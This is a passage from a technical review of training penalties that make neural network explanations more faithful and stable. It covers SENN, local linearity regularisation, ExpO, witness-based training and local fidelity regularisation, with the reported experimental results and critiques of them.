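4. A second backward pass, which runs back through the first three steps, computes how the penalty changes with each parameter of the network.

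This procedure, double backpropagation, takes extra time, as well as extra memory to store the intermediate results of the first backward pass. It also involves second derivatives. For example, a single unit s(ax) has the slope a·s′(ax), whose derivative with respect to the parameter a is s′(ax) + ax·s″(ax). For a ReLU, s″ is zero except at the point where the unit switches. The penalty can therefore adjust the slopes of the linear pieces, but it provides no information about where to put the boundaries between them.

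When the concepts are learned, the penalty also needs the Jacobian of the encoder, which normally takes about one more backward pass per concept. Sawada and Nakamura (2022), in *C-SENN*, could not run the original SENN on photographs from a driving dataset. They attribute this to the extra computation and to the large decoder that reconstructs the images. Their version applies the penalty to the intermediate features of an object detector instead of to the pixels. By the chain rule, a perfect match at the intermediate features implies a perfect match at the pixels, but a small mismatch can become larger at the pixels if the features respond strongly to small changes in the image.

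Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2021), in *Interpretable Models for Granger Causality Using Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, avoid the second differentiation. They forecast several time series from their own past values and penalise the squared difference between the coefficients at consecutive time steps. A zero penalty is a stronger condition here than for a SENN, because the coefficients then never change and the model is an ordinary linear forecast on the training data. On simulated series with known influences, their model was about as good as other neural methods at detecting which series affect which, and better at finding whether an effect is positive or negative. This is useful evidence about the signs of coefficients, but their penalty, unlike SENN's, directly limits how much the coefficients vary.

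### The original experiments

Predictive accuracy held up well and sometimes even rose with the penalty. On the COMPAS data, which contain criminal reoffending risk scores from a commercial algorithm, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's SENN reached 82.02 per cent, compared with 78.54 per cent for logistic regression. On handwritten digits, accuracy fell from 99.11 per cent without the penalty to 98.7 per cent at the strongest setting, λ = 1. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the SENN reached 78.56 per cent, which they describe as on a par with regularised models of that size.

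Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola tested faithfulness by removing features one at a time, measuring the drop in the predicted class's probability, and correlating the drops with the explanation's scores. They plot the results for SENN, LIME and SHAP on several tabular datasets. But they remove a feature from a SENN by setting its coefficient to zero and keeping the others fixed. For the credit applicant with 595 points, removing debt this way gives 640 points, because the formula assigned −45 to debt. An applicant who actually has no debt would get new coefficients and perhaps quite a different score. The test therefore mostly confirms that the contributions add up to the score, which they do in any SENN, including one with badly misleading coefficients. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola consider this kind of removal more reliable than blanking out pixels. It does avoid unrealistic inputs, but only because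 it never changes the input.

The stability test is more informative. For each input x, they search a small neighbourhood for the point y with the largest value of

‖θ(x) − θ(y)‖ / ‖h(x) − h(y)‖.

SENN was consistently and substantially more stable than all the other methods. If anything, the comparison disadvantaged SENN, because it is differentiable and its worst case could be searched for by following gradients, whereas each search had to be limited to 40 evaluations for LIME and 200 for the other methods. The paper also shows the explanations for two people in the COMPAS data who differ only in whether the record lists them as African American. The two explanations were more consistent with each other when the model was trained with the penalty.

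The ‖x‖ example shows that the penalty can't guarantee this stability, so the result has to come from the way networks learn. It is plausible that nearly constant coefficients are the easiest way for them to get a low penalty. But neither experiment measured how well the coefficients at one input predict the output at another.

### A replication and an attack

Elbaghdadi, Hussain and colleagues, in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, rebuilt the SENN from its published description because the available code seemed to have a major bug. Their accuracies on COMPAS and the digits were similar to the original ones, but as the penalty grew, accuracy fell significantly more than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola had reported. They also struggled to find a digit whose explanation made sense, and concluded that good explanations were not reproducible. They mostly blame the learned concepts, which overlapped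 and were hard to interpret. Replacing the encoder with one designed to separate the sources of variation in the images helped somewhat, but the concepts still overlapped.

In *Analyzing the Interpretability Robustness of Self-Explaining Models*, Zheng, Fernandes and Prakash (2019) trained a SENN with 12 concepts on handwritten digits, then attacked the concepts. They found a small change to a picture of a 9 that brought its concept values close to those of a 2, while the network still classified it as a 9 and the coefficients hardly changed. Across the test set, the altered digits were often closer in concept values to a digit from another class than unaltered digits were to the nearest member of their own class.

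Zheng and colleagues had expected the coefficients to respond as if the picture showed a 2, and they leave open why this didn't happen. The altered 9 and the real 2 have similar concept values but different predicted classes. Since the output is the sum of coefficients times concepts, the coefficients must account for most of the difference, which suggests that much of the classification takes place in them. The SENN's definition of stability allows this because it applies only to inputs that are close together, unlike a 9 and a 2.

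They also attacked PrototypeDL, a network whose concepts are distances to 15 learned example images, or prototypes. Its coefficients are perfectly stable because they are the same for every input. Before the attack, the closest prototype to one picture of a 2 was also a 2, at a distance of 0.23. After the attack, the closest prototype was a 0, at a distance of 0.94, but the network still predicted a 2.

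These attacks don't apply to tabular models that use the features themselves as concepts. But they do show that when a network learns its concepts, a penalty on the coefficients leaves those concepts unprotected. *Self-Explaining Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Network Resource Allocation* (2025) still adopts SENN's penalty for a system that learns to allocate mobile network capacity, and relies on λ to control stability.

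### Training the function to be straighter

Other researchers penalise the curvature of the function itself, usually to protect image classifiers against adversarial examples rather than to explain predictions. Adversarial examples are images with tiny changes designed to cause a wrong prediction. The standard defence, adversarial training, searches for the most damaging change to each training image and trains on the result. The search takes many gradient steps, and with too few, the network can learn a loss so jagged that weak attacks fail but stronger ones succeed.

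Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, prevent this by training the loss ℓ to stay close to its tangent. Their measure of non-linearity is the tangent's largest error within a limit ε on the change to any pixel:

γ(ε, x) = max over δ of |ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

By the triangle inequality, a change δ within the limit can alter the loss by at most |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| + γ(ε, x). The method therefore adds both terms to the training loss, evaluated at the δ where the linear approximation is least accurate.

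| Dataset and limit on pixel change | Training | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Adversarial | 85.3% | 49.8% |
| | Linearity penalty | 86.3% | 52.8% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Adversarial | 69.2% | 39.7% |
| | Linearity penalty | 72.7% | 47.0% |
| ImageNet, 16/255 | Adversarial | 64.1% | 6.3% |
| | Linearity penalty | 51.2% | 6.1% |

At 4/255 on ImageNet, training with the penalty needed two search steps instead of 30 and took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255, the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by 13 percentage points compared with adversarial training and gave no extra protection.

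Unlike SENN's penalty, this one covers a neighbourhood of definite size and does restrict the function. But it makes the loss more linear, whereas an explanation describes the output. When a prediction is confident and correct, the loss stays almost flat even as the logits change. With two classes, increasing the correct class's logit lead from 10 to 12 lowers the loss only from 0.000045 to 0.000006. The logits could therefore curve a good deal inside the neighbourhood without raising the penalty much. The other term, |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|, encourages small gradients, so part of the effect is to make the loss change less, which is different from making it easier to describe.

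Penalties of this kind also need double backpropagation. ELLE, a method from Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, avoids it. As *SORA* (2026) describes the procedure, ELLE draws two random points xₐ and x_b near the input and a third point x_c = (1 − α)xₐ + αx_b on the line between them. The penalty is

|ℓ(x_c) − (1 − α)ℓ(xₐ) − αℓ(x_b)|².

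This is zero for a straight line. For ℓ(x) = x², the quantity inside the bars has size α(1 − α)(xₐ − x_b)², so it grows with the curvature and with the distance between the points. Computing it takes three forward passes and no gradient with respect to the input. The same method would work on a network's output instead of its loss. However, the formula contains no coefficients, so using it could make an IMN's function straighter without making the IMN's coefficients describe that function.

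Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, address explanations directly and go further by guaranteeing a limit on how much the gradient can change. They replace each input value with an interval and carry the lower and upper bounds through the forward and backward passes. This gives a box containing every gradient the network could have near that input. Calculating the box takes about as much computation as four forward passes, and the network can be trained to make it smaller. The bounds are usually wider than the gradient's true range, so the guaranteed limit is conservative.

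For gradient explanations, such a guarantee also limits the error. If the j-th partial derivative of the output varies by at most cⱼ over the box of inputs, the tangent's error after a step d within the box is at most Σⱼ cⱼ|dⱼ|. For example, suppose the output is x₁x₂ and each feature can move by up to 0.1 from (1, 2). The partial derivatives range from 1.9 to 2.1 and from 0.9 to 1.1, so each varies by 0.2, and the error at (1.1, 2.1) is at most 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.04. The actual error is 0.01.

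Wicker and colleagues report that only their method could train networks with certified explanations on all six of their datasets. They also show that an extreme constraint turns the network trained on the half-moons data into a single linear classifier. Its explanation is perfectly stable and accurate everywhere, but no straight line can separate the two moons.

### Does stability cost faithfulness?

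Smoothing an explanation to make it more robust can also make it less faithful. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove this trade-off for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input. They also prove that the robustness of a model determines the robustness of its explanations, so a robust model has robust explanations without smoothing. They support their theory with experiments on six explanation methods and four network designs.

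How much faithfulness SmoothGrad loses depends on the size of the changes the explanation is supposed to predict. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0.05, averaging the gradient over normal noise with standard deviation 0.1 gives a slope of 0.38, because about 69 per cent of the noisy copies have a slope of 1 and 31 per cent have a slope of −1.

| | Plain gradient | Smoothed gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at x = 0.05 | 1 | 0.38 |
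| Slope at x = −0.05 | −1 | −0.38 |
| Scaled infidelity, steps with standard deviation 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| Scaled infidelity, steps with standard deviation 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.46 |

Smoothing makes the slope steadier in this example. It also makes the slope less faithful for small steps, but more faithful for steps as large as the noise. With normal noise, the smoothed gradient has the lowest possible squared error for steps of the same width. This is probably why Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging could both improve stability and reduce infidelity.

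Experiments with a different smoothing method fit this account. *Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found that smoothing slightly lowered the faithfulness of some explanations on the usual metrics but raised it significantly on metrics that allow for noise in the input. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye, 2024) describes a trade-off between fidelity and another kind of stability, which is how little the explanation changes when the network is retrained on a different random sample. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) recommends that studies state the assumptions behind their explanations, including the choice of perturbations. A claim that robustness reduces faithfulness is hard to interpret unless those assumptions are stated.

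More stable attributions can also be less useful when no smoothing is applied. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) compares attribution methods on five image classifiers by how well they locate the right part of an image and how many pixels have attributions guaranteed to hold under small changes. Plain gradients at the input layer were among the best at locating the right part but had almost no guaranteed robustness. At the final layer, they were among the most robust but picked out locations roughly at random.

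A training penalty has an advantage over smoothing after training because it changes the model along with the explanation. If training produces a straighter function, that function's gradient is steadier and stays accurate over a longer distance. But the function is less able to fit the data, as in the half-moons example. So "for free" seems right about the explanation but leaves out how much worse the model may fit the data once it is made robust.

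Evidence that robust training improves faithfulness in practice is mixed. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports an empirical link between the two in language classifiers, but notes that its metrics are not comprehensive and that the link still needs a theoretical explanation. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help uncover faithful ones, but acknowledges that the relationship may depend on how faithfulness is measured.

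*Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) tests this link with training objectives that steer a network's explanations as well as its predictions. Its fidelity test checks whether changing the features an explanation ranks highest affects the output sooner and more strongly than changing those it ranks lowest. The networks that relied least on misleading shortcuts had more faithful explanations in some settings, but the gains were weak and depended on the network's architecture and the explanation method. Like other ranking scores, the test can't detect attributions of the wrong size.

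## Does penalising linear error across a neighbourhood help ordinary networks?

An ordinary network outputs no coefficients, so a linear explanation must be fitted after training and may fit poorly. SENN's penalty compares coefficients with the gradient at single points. A neighbourhood penalty instead raises the training loss when no simple model fits the network's outputs around a training input. In experiments, explanations of networks trained this way were more accurate, usually with little change in prediction error. Part of the gain seems to come from the network learning a simpler function.

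### Training a network with local witnesses

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, train a network f, the predictor, together with many simple models that they call witnesses. Each training input xᵢ has a neighbourhood B(xᵢ), which is a set of similar inputs. Its witness g is the linear model or small decision tree that best fits the predictor's outputs there. The symmetric version of the method minimises

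Σᵢ [L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + min over g of (λ/|B(xᵢ)|) Σ over xⱼ in B(xᵢ) of Δ(f(xⱼ), g(xⱼ))],

where L is the prediction loss and Δ measures disagreement, for example by squared error. The paper describes this as a cooperative game, because both the predictor and the witnesses change to reduce their disagreement.

In the symmetric version, each output belongs to several neighbourhoods, whose witnesses may disagree about it. The asymmetric version still fits each witness ĝᵢ to its whole neighbourhood, but compares the predictor with it only at the central input:

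Σᵢ [L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λΔ(f(xᵢ), ĝᵢ(xᵢ))].

This penalty changes the predictions themselves. If both terms are squared errors and the predictor is flexible enough to take any value at each input, the asymmetric version settles where

f(xᵢ) = (yᵢ + λĝᵢ(xᵢ))/(1 + λ).

If λ = 1, the label is 10 and the witness predicts 6, the network outputs 8. A larger λ moves the output closer to the witness's prediction.

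A linear witness with d coefficients can usually match any d outputs exactly, so the penalty has an effect only if each neighbourhood contains at least d + 1 inputs, as Lee and colleagues prove. For a decision-tree witness of depth k, the minimum is 2ᵏ + 1. They also point out that strict local linearity everywhere would make the whole function linear, so a useful network can only be approximately linear in each neighbourhood.

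They tested the method on Tox21, a set of 7,831 molecules with 12 toxicity labels. The predictor was a network that processes molecular graphs, and the witnesses were decision trees that check whether a molecule contains particular substructures. Besides the symmetric penalty, they tried a hard limit on disagreement in every neighbourhood. The agreement scores below are the share of pairs that the witness and the predictor rank in the same order.

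| | Ordinary training | Symmetric penalty | Hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor's AUROC | 0.815 | 0.826 | 0.744 |
| Agreement within neighbourhoods | 0.735 | 0.759 | 0.764 |
| Agreement across the test set | 0.922 | 0.967 | 0.959 |

The symmetric penalty improved agreement without hurting prediction, but the local improvement was small. Only about 60 per cent of the molecules had a neighbourhood of more than two molecules. Even the smallest tree can separate two molecules, so the other neighbourhoods added little or nothing to the penalty.

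A second experiment used vibration measurements from four machine bearings. The network forecast 20 time steps from the previous 80, and each witness was a linear formula that predicts the next step from the last two. The table gives the results for the asymmetric version, in hundredths.

| | λ = 0 (ordinary) | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 | Linear model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast error | 8.14 | 8.06 | 8.31 | 9.28 | 9.83 |
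| Gap between network and witness | 4.20 | 4.18 | 3.43 | 1.13 | 0 |
| Change in witness coefficients per step | 7.34 | 7.20 | 5.71 | 1.18 | 0 |

At λ = 0.1 the forecasts improved slightly, but the gap hardly changed. At λ = 10 the gap fell by 73 per cent, but the network lost about two thirds of its advantage over the linear model. Setting λ = 1 looks like the best compromise, as it made the gap 18 per cent smaller and the error 2 per cent larger. The symmetric version gave almost the same results but trained more slowly, at 14.6 sequences per second instead of 20.6.

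### ExpO's penalty

Molecules and time series come with natural neighbours, but most rows of a table don't. ExpO (explanation-based optimisation) creates neighbours by adding random noise to each row. Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2020, calculate the penalty for a training input x as follows:

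1. Draw m points x′₁, …, x′ₘ from a normal distribution centred on x.
2. Compute the network's output ŷⱼ at each point.
3. Find the linear coefficients β that minimise Σⱼ(ŷⱼ − β·x′ⱼ)².
4. Return the average squared residual, (1/m) Σⱼ(ŷⱼ − β·x′ⱼ)².

Training minimises the prediction loss plus γ times this residual, averaged over the training inputs. The printed formula has no intercept, but a constant feature equal to 1 supplies one. Training discards the fitted β, and the user afterwards runs LIME or a similar method on the network as usual.

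For the function x₁x₂, with many samples and noise of standard deviation s, the penalty is s⁴, the part of the neighbourhood error that comes from curvature. The penalty is 0.0001 at s = 0.1 and 0.0625 at s = 0.5, the width that Plumb and colleagues use for training. This width is large because they standardise every feature, so an input is typically about a third as far from its noisy copies as two randomly chosen rows are from each other.

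ExpO needs no gradient with respect to the input, so it avoids the double backpropagation of SENN's penalty. Most of its computation is the regression in step 3. With d features, this takes on the order of d³ + d²m operations for every training input, plus m evaluations of the network. Since m has to grow with d for the residual to be above zero, the total grows at least as fast as d³, which is about 1,300 for 11 features, 730,000 for 90, and 480 million for the 784 pixels of a small digit image.

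ExpO-1D, a variant that needs less computation, varies one randomly chosen feature and penalises the residual of a straight-line fit. Apart from running the network, the computation it needs no longer depends on d. But it can't detect interactions between features. For example, x₁x₂ is linear in each feature when the other is fixed, so the penalty is zero everywhere.

### A fitted line or a tangent?

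SENN's penalty uses the gradient, which gives the tangent, or first-order Taylor approximation. Plumb and colleagues prefer a fitted line because its neighbourhood can have any width, whereas the tangent depends only on the function's behaviour at a single point. They plot a wavy function whose tangents at two nearby inputs have very different slopes, while a line fitted over the whole interval follows the general trend.

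The function f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(100x) has this property. It rises at an average rate of 1 with a tiny ripple, but its tangent has a slope of 2 at x = 0 and almost 0 at x = 0.031. A line fitted around x = 0 with noise of standard deviation 0.1 has a slope of 1. The fitted line's mean squared error over that neighbourhood is 0.00005, compared with 0.01 for the tangent at x = 0.

For a small enough step, the tangent is still the better explanation. With normally distributed noise, the slope of the fitted line equals the smoothed gradient, so the same trade-off between small and large steps applies. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) notes that methods that smooth a network after training explain a simpler surrogate instead of the original network. It uses the term "explanation gap" for the difference between the surrogate's explanation and the original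 network's.

ExpO trains the network to make the tangent and the fitted line agree, which would remove the need to choose between them. This may not work for small ripples. The ripple in the example adds only 0.00005 to the penalty, so it could easily remain after training. A gradient explanation could then still give a slope of 2 at one input and 0 at the next. ExpO is therefore better suited to explanations that cover a neighbourhood, such as LIME's, than to plain gradients.

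Plumb and colleagues also distinguish their penalty from a penalty on steepness. The function 100x is very steep, but a linear explanation describes it perfectly, so ExpO's penalty on it is zero. For images, they instead penalise changes in the output, using the average of (f(x′) − f(x))² over nearby points, because they think single pixels have no meaning that a linear formula could convey. On handwritten digits, this second penalty, ExpO-Stability, reduced the instability of gradient explanations from 6.94 to 0.0008, while accuracy stayed at 99 per cent. This result is less impressive than it looks, because if the scores are squared distances, as in the paper's definition, dividing every gradient by 93 would reduce them as much without making the explanations more consistent relative to their size.

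### Does the benefit reach new inputs?

ExpO penalises the residual only around training inputs, so the network could in principle remain hard to explain elsewhere. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) give a bound on this. Let r(f, x) be the expected squared residual of the best linear fit around x. Suppose the variance of the network's outputs within any neighbourhood of width σ is at most C(σ). Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over n training inputs,

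E[r(f, x)] ≤ (1/n) Σᵢ r(f, xᵢ) + C(σ)√(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

The left side is the average residual on new inputs, and the first term on the right is the average on the training inputs. With 1,000 training inputs and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is about 0.04 × C(σ).

A best linear fit does at least as well as a constant, so every residual lies between 0 and C(σ). Hoeffding's inequality then limits how far the average of n such values is likely to be from its expectation. But the inequality requires the n values to be independent, and f was trained on those same n inputs. The bound as proved holds for a network fixed in advance, or for inputs kept out of training. To cover the trained network, it would need a further term for the flexibility of the network family. The measurements on test data are better evidence that the benefit extends to new inputs.

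### Regression and hospital data

Plumb and colleagues compared ordinary and ExpO-trained networks on seven regression datasets. They explained the networks' predictions on test inputs with LIME and MAPLE, a method that uses an ensemble of decision trees to choose neighbouring rows for a linear fit. They standardised the outcomes, so an error of 1 equals the variance of the outcome. The table shows the results for four of the datasets, averaged over 20 training runs.

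| Dataset | Rows, features | Prediction error: ordinary | ExpO | LIME neighbourhood error: ordinary | ExpO | ExpO-1D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 506, 11 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.140 | 0.057 | 0.064 |
| Red wine | 1,599, 11 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.033 | 0.0025 | 0.0029 |
| Communities | 1,993, 102 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.110 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| Song release year | 515,345, 90 | 0.583 | 0.557 | 0.117 | 0.029 | 0.058 |

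"Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability" reports that ExpO often improved the explanation scores by more than 50 per cent and that the smallest gains were around 25 per cent. A few gains were slightly smaller than that, such as the 23 per cent fall in MAPLE's neighbourhood error on the communities data, from 0.31 to 0.24. Prediction error fell on three datasets and stayed about the same on the others. The one-dimensional variant improved explanations less on average, and its prediction error on the communities data was 0.55.

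The selection procedure may have helped ExpO's accuracy a little. Plumb and colleagues chose the network design without the penalty, then tried six penalty weights on that design and kept the one with the best validation loss. That gave ExpO six chances to find an accurate network. It also means that the results cover only light penalties, so they don't show how much a stronger penalty would reduce accuracy.

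Ordinary L1 and L2 penalties on the network's parameters had almost no effect on explanation quality. On the housing data, LIME's neighbourhood error was 0.14 without a penalty, 0.13 with L1 and 0.12 with L2. On the wine data, L2 raised the error from 0.033 to 0.047. The exception was a nearly linear dataset on which every error was already tiny. Generic regularisation is therefore unlikely to explain ExpO's gains.

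The neighbourhood errors give limited information about the coefficients. On the housing data, LIME's formula for the ordinary network had a squared error of 0.14 both at the input itself and across the neighbourhood. For songs, the two figures were 0.116 and 0.117. Most of the measured error was therefore already present at the input, and most of the improvement came from reducing it there. Errors in the coefficients add little because Plumb and colleagues tested the explanations with noise of standard deviation 0.1, so a coefficient that is wrong by 0.3 adds only 0.0009 to the squared error. A SENN or an IMN has no error at the input, because its formula is exact there.

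The hospital task was to predict which of 9,104 seriously ill patients would die in hospital. Accuracy was 83.0 per cent with ordinary training, 83.4 per cent with ExpO and 82.0 per cent with ExpO-1D. For the logit of one class, LIME's neighbourhood error fell from 0.182 to 0.051 with ExpO and to 0.085 with ExpO-1D. MAPLE's fell from 0.035 to 0.018 and 0.025 respectively.

Some of this fall could come from smaller logits. Halving every logit leaves the predicted class unchanged and cuts the squared error of a linear explanation by 75 per cent. Shrinkage can't explain the whole fall, because shrinkage alone would have reduced LIME's and MAPLE's errors by the same proportion, and ExpO reduced them by 72 and 49 per cent. Still, the regression results are stronger evidence, since a network that shrank its outputs on a regression task would predict badly.

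### The comparison with SENN

Plumb and colleagues compared ExpO with SENN on a breast cancer classification task. They trained one ExpO network for accuracy and another with a penalty strong enough to bring its accuracy down to SENN's. They explained all three networks with LIME and MAPLE. Lower values are better in every column except accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy | LIME neighbourhood error | MAPLE neighbourhood error | LIME instability |
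|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpO, tuned for accuracy | 99% | 0.1 | 0.039 | 0.0024 |
| ExpO, strong penalty | 92% | 0.0035 | 0.0014 | 0.000024 |
| SENN | 92% | 0.013 | 0.014 | 0.00075 |

They conclude that ExpO can produce a network that is either more accurate than SENN or equally accurate and easier to explain. SENN's accuracy has a standard error of 3.3 percentage points, so the true gap between it and the more accurate ExpO network could be considerably smaller or larger than 7 points.

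But LIME and MAPLE are the wrong explainers for a network that already supplies coefficients. One of the paper's reviewers wrote that "Nobody should apply LIME to SENNs" (NeurIPS, 2020). On this task, SENN's own coefficients had a neighbourhood error of 0.000031 and an instability of 0.0021. The error was about 110 times lower, and the instability about 90 times higher, than LIME's for the strongly penalised ExpO network, though Plumb and colleagues call the figures generally comparable.

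The same reviewer argued that SENN's explanations are fully accurate by definition. This is true only at the input being explained, so measuring their error across the neighbourhood was the right test. It would have been more useful as the main comparison than as an afterthought.

### Can people use the explanations?

Plumb and colleagues recruited 60 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to bring predicted house prices into a target range. In each of five rounds, a participant did this twice for the same house, once with an ordinary network and once with an ExpO-trained network. At each step, the participant raised or lowered one feature by a fixed amount, then saw the new price and a new explanation.

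The interface hid the features' names, so nobody could rely on knowledge of houses. It also hid the signs of the coefficients and arranged the buttons so that, according to the explanation, "+" would always raise the price. If "+" lowered the price, the explanation had the wrong sign for that change. Unlike the neighbourhood errors, the task therefore depends directly on whether the coefficients predict the effect of a real step.

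After the study, the researchers removed six participants who took an extremely large number of steps in at least one round, probably by clicking at random. The remaining 54 took 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with the ordinary one.

| | ExpO | Ordinary | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations were more useful | 28 | 11 | 15 |
| Price changed more as expected | 26 | 11 | 17 |

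The two networks respond differently to the same change, so the difference in steps doesn't come only from the quality of the explanations. In five sample explanations of housing predictions from the paper, the largest coefficient averages 0.46 for the ExpO network and 0.33 for the ordinary one. If the networks in the study were similar, pressing the button with the largest coefficient would have moved the price about 40 per cent further with ExpO. Participants could then have needed roughly 30 per cent fewer steps with ExpO even if both explanations were perfectly accurate, which matches the difference in the study.

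The participants' answers are harder to explain this way. More than twice as many said the price changed as expected with the ExpO network as with the ordinary one, and one wrote that the ordinary network's predictions "seemed completely unrelated to how the price actually changed". Some preferred the ordinary network because they reached the target quickly with it. Plumb and colleagues suspect that its unpredictable jumps sometimes landed in the target range by luck.

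They acknowledge that a study with human participants can't fully isolate the effect of ExpO, so they also tested a simple program. With current price y, target t and coefficients cᵢ, it chooses feature i with a probability proportional to exp(−λ||cᵢ| − |y − t||). At λ = 0 the explanation has no effect on the choice, and at high λ the program nearly always picks the feature whose predicted effect is closest in size to the change needed. The program also needed fewer steps with the ExpO network. This result can't be due to participants learning or guessing, but it could be due to larger coefficients. The difference between the networks at λ = 0 would be the natural baseline for separating the effect of larger coefficients from that of better explanations.

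The task was also easier than most real uses of an explanation. Every change counted as equally practical, although someone refused a loan can't add ten years of credit history, and participants got a new explanation after every step. Plumb and colleagues note that ExpO doesn't protect against deliberate manipulation or stop explanations from inflating people's trust in a model.

The NeurIPS reviewers mostly liked the user study but were less convinced by the rest. Two of them objected that ExpO was bound to improve the scores it was trained to improve. This objection is only partly fair, since the gains appeared on new inputs and with MAPLE, which chooses its own neighbourhoods. One reviewer thought the d³ computation made ExpO unusable for the high-dimensional inputs where people most need explanations. Others wanted preregistered hypotheses and a comparison with other explanation methods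 in the user study. Several found the technique only a small advance on earlier work.

Improving one measure of explanation quality doesn't necessarily improve another. *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) retrained models with ExpO's penalty on seven classification datasets. It counted how many of a person's features must change to a reference value before the predicted class changes, and found that ExpO did not make this number small. On a large diabetes dataset, an ExpO-trained network had an AUROC of 0.60 and took 4,372 seconds to train, compared with 0.64 and 318 seconds for a network trained on the same schedule with the paper's own sparsity penalty. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) gives a similar warning about training image models with penalties that make explanations highlight the right part of a picture.

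### A better explanation or a simpler network?

ExpO changes the network, so the explanations describe a different function from the one ordinary training would have produced. In the housing examples, the coefficient on the share of lower-status residents is about −0.25 for the ordinary network and −0.47 for the ExpO network, while the coefficient on distance to employment centres shrinks from about −0.3 to −0.16. The two networks predict prices about equally well but seem to weigh the features differently.

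On the wine data, the ExpO network looks almost like a single linear regression. Plumb and colleagues give LIME's coefficients for five wines:

| Feature | Ordinary network | ExpO network |
|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 0.24 to 0.29 | 0.30 for all five |
| Sulphates | 0.13 to 0.38 | 0.16 to 0.18 |
| Volatile acidity | −0.16 to −0.10 | −0.23 to −0.22 |

With ExpO, LIME's neighbourhood error was at most 0.0082 for these five wines, so nearly the same formula described the network accurately at all of them. The ExpO network also predicted as well as the ordinary one, so the ordinary network's extra curvature apparently had little predictive value. That is a good reason to prefer the simpler function, but it also suggests comparing the network with a linear regression, which is even easier to explain. The wine results don't include that comparison.

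A method that doesn't change the predictor can't improve explanations by simplifying it. In *Self-explaining Hierarchical Model for Intraoperative Time Series*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2022) predict complications after surgery with a recurrent network, which processes measurements in order. They train a second network to output linear coefficients that match the recurrent network's gradient at randomly perturbed points. The second network can be trained separately, without affecting the predictions. Its explanations were more stable than LIME's and better at identifying influential measurements.

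The explanations still described the output poorly. The mean squared difference between the summed contributions and the predicted probability was 0.233, compared with 0.296 for LIME. Always answering 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25. One likely reason is that the formula has no intercept. As with LocalGLMnet, this means that coefficients that match the gradient generally can't also reproduce the output.

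ExpO's penalty doesn't solve the problem of networks that generate their own coefficients either, because it doesn't use those coefficients. An earlier workshop paper, *Game-Theoretic Interpretability for Temporal Modeling* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), adapted the witness method to such networks. It split the output into the generated intercept and the sum of the contributions. One penalty keeps the intercept close to constant within a neighbourhood, and the other keeps the sum close to a fitted linear model. On share prices, this reduced the combined disagreement with the witnesses by 30 per cent and the variation of the coefficients by 20 per cent, while the forecast error rose only from 0.01475 to 0.01479.

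These penalties prevent the intercept from absorbing the whole prediction, but they still let one feature absorb it. The degenerate network computes x₁ + 3x₂ but reports the coefficients (7, 0) at (2, 4). The sum of its contributions is still exactly linear, so a fitted witness matches it perfectly and both penalties are zero, as is ExpO's. A penalty can detect the error only if it uses the generated coefficients themselves to predict the neighbouring outputs, as Hammer and colleagues' penalty does.

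## Does local fidelity regularisation repair networks that generate their own coefficients?

Hammer and colleagues proposed local fidelity regularisation (LFR) in June 2026 to stop an IMN's coefficients from collapsing onto one feature or the intercept. Their penalty uses the generated coefficients to predict the network's outputs at neighbouring points, and in most of their experiments it made those predictions much more accurate. The improvement depended heavily on the backbone, and some of it seems to come from a smoother network rather than better coefficients. The penalty also leaves some directions unchecked, so it can't guarantee a faithful explanation.

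### How the penalty works

The penalty treats each training row x as an anchor and works as follows:

1. Find neighbours of the anchor among the training rows. In classification they must belong to the anchor's class, and in regression they must have a similar target value.
2. Choose a point x̃ = x + u(x′ − x) on the line between the anchor and a neighbour x′, with u between 0 and 1.
3. Run the whole IMN on x̃ to get its actual output f(x̃). The backbone generates new coefficients for this.
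4. Predict the output at x̃ with the anchor's coefficients instead: w₀(x) + Σⱼ wⱼ(x)x̃ⱼ.
5. Square the gap between the two outputs, and average over the sampled points.

Training then minimises prediction loss + λ × L1 penalty + γ × LFR penalty. Setting γ to zero gives the original IMN. Hammer and colleagues say the L1 penalty encourages collapse, but they keep it because it improved predictions and sparsity.

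The linear target x₁ + 3x₂ shows how the two penalties compete. Suppose the anchor is (2, 4), where the output is 14, and its neighbours are (3, 4) and (2, 5). Suppose also that the penalty samples the point halfway between the anchor and each neighbour.

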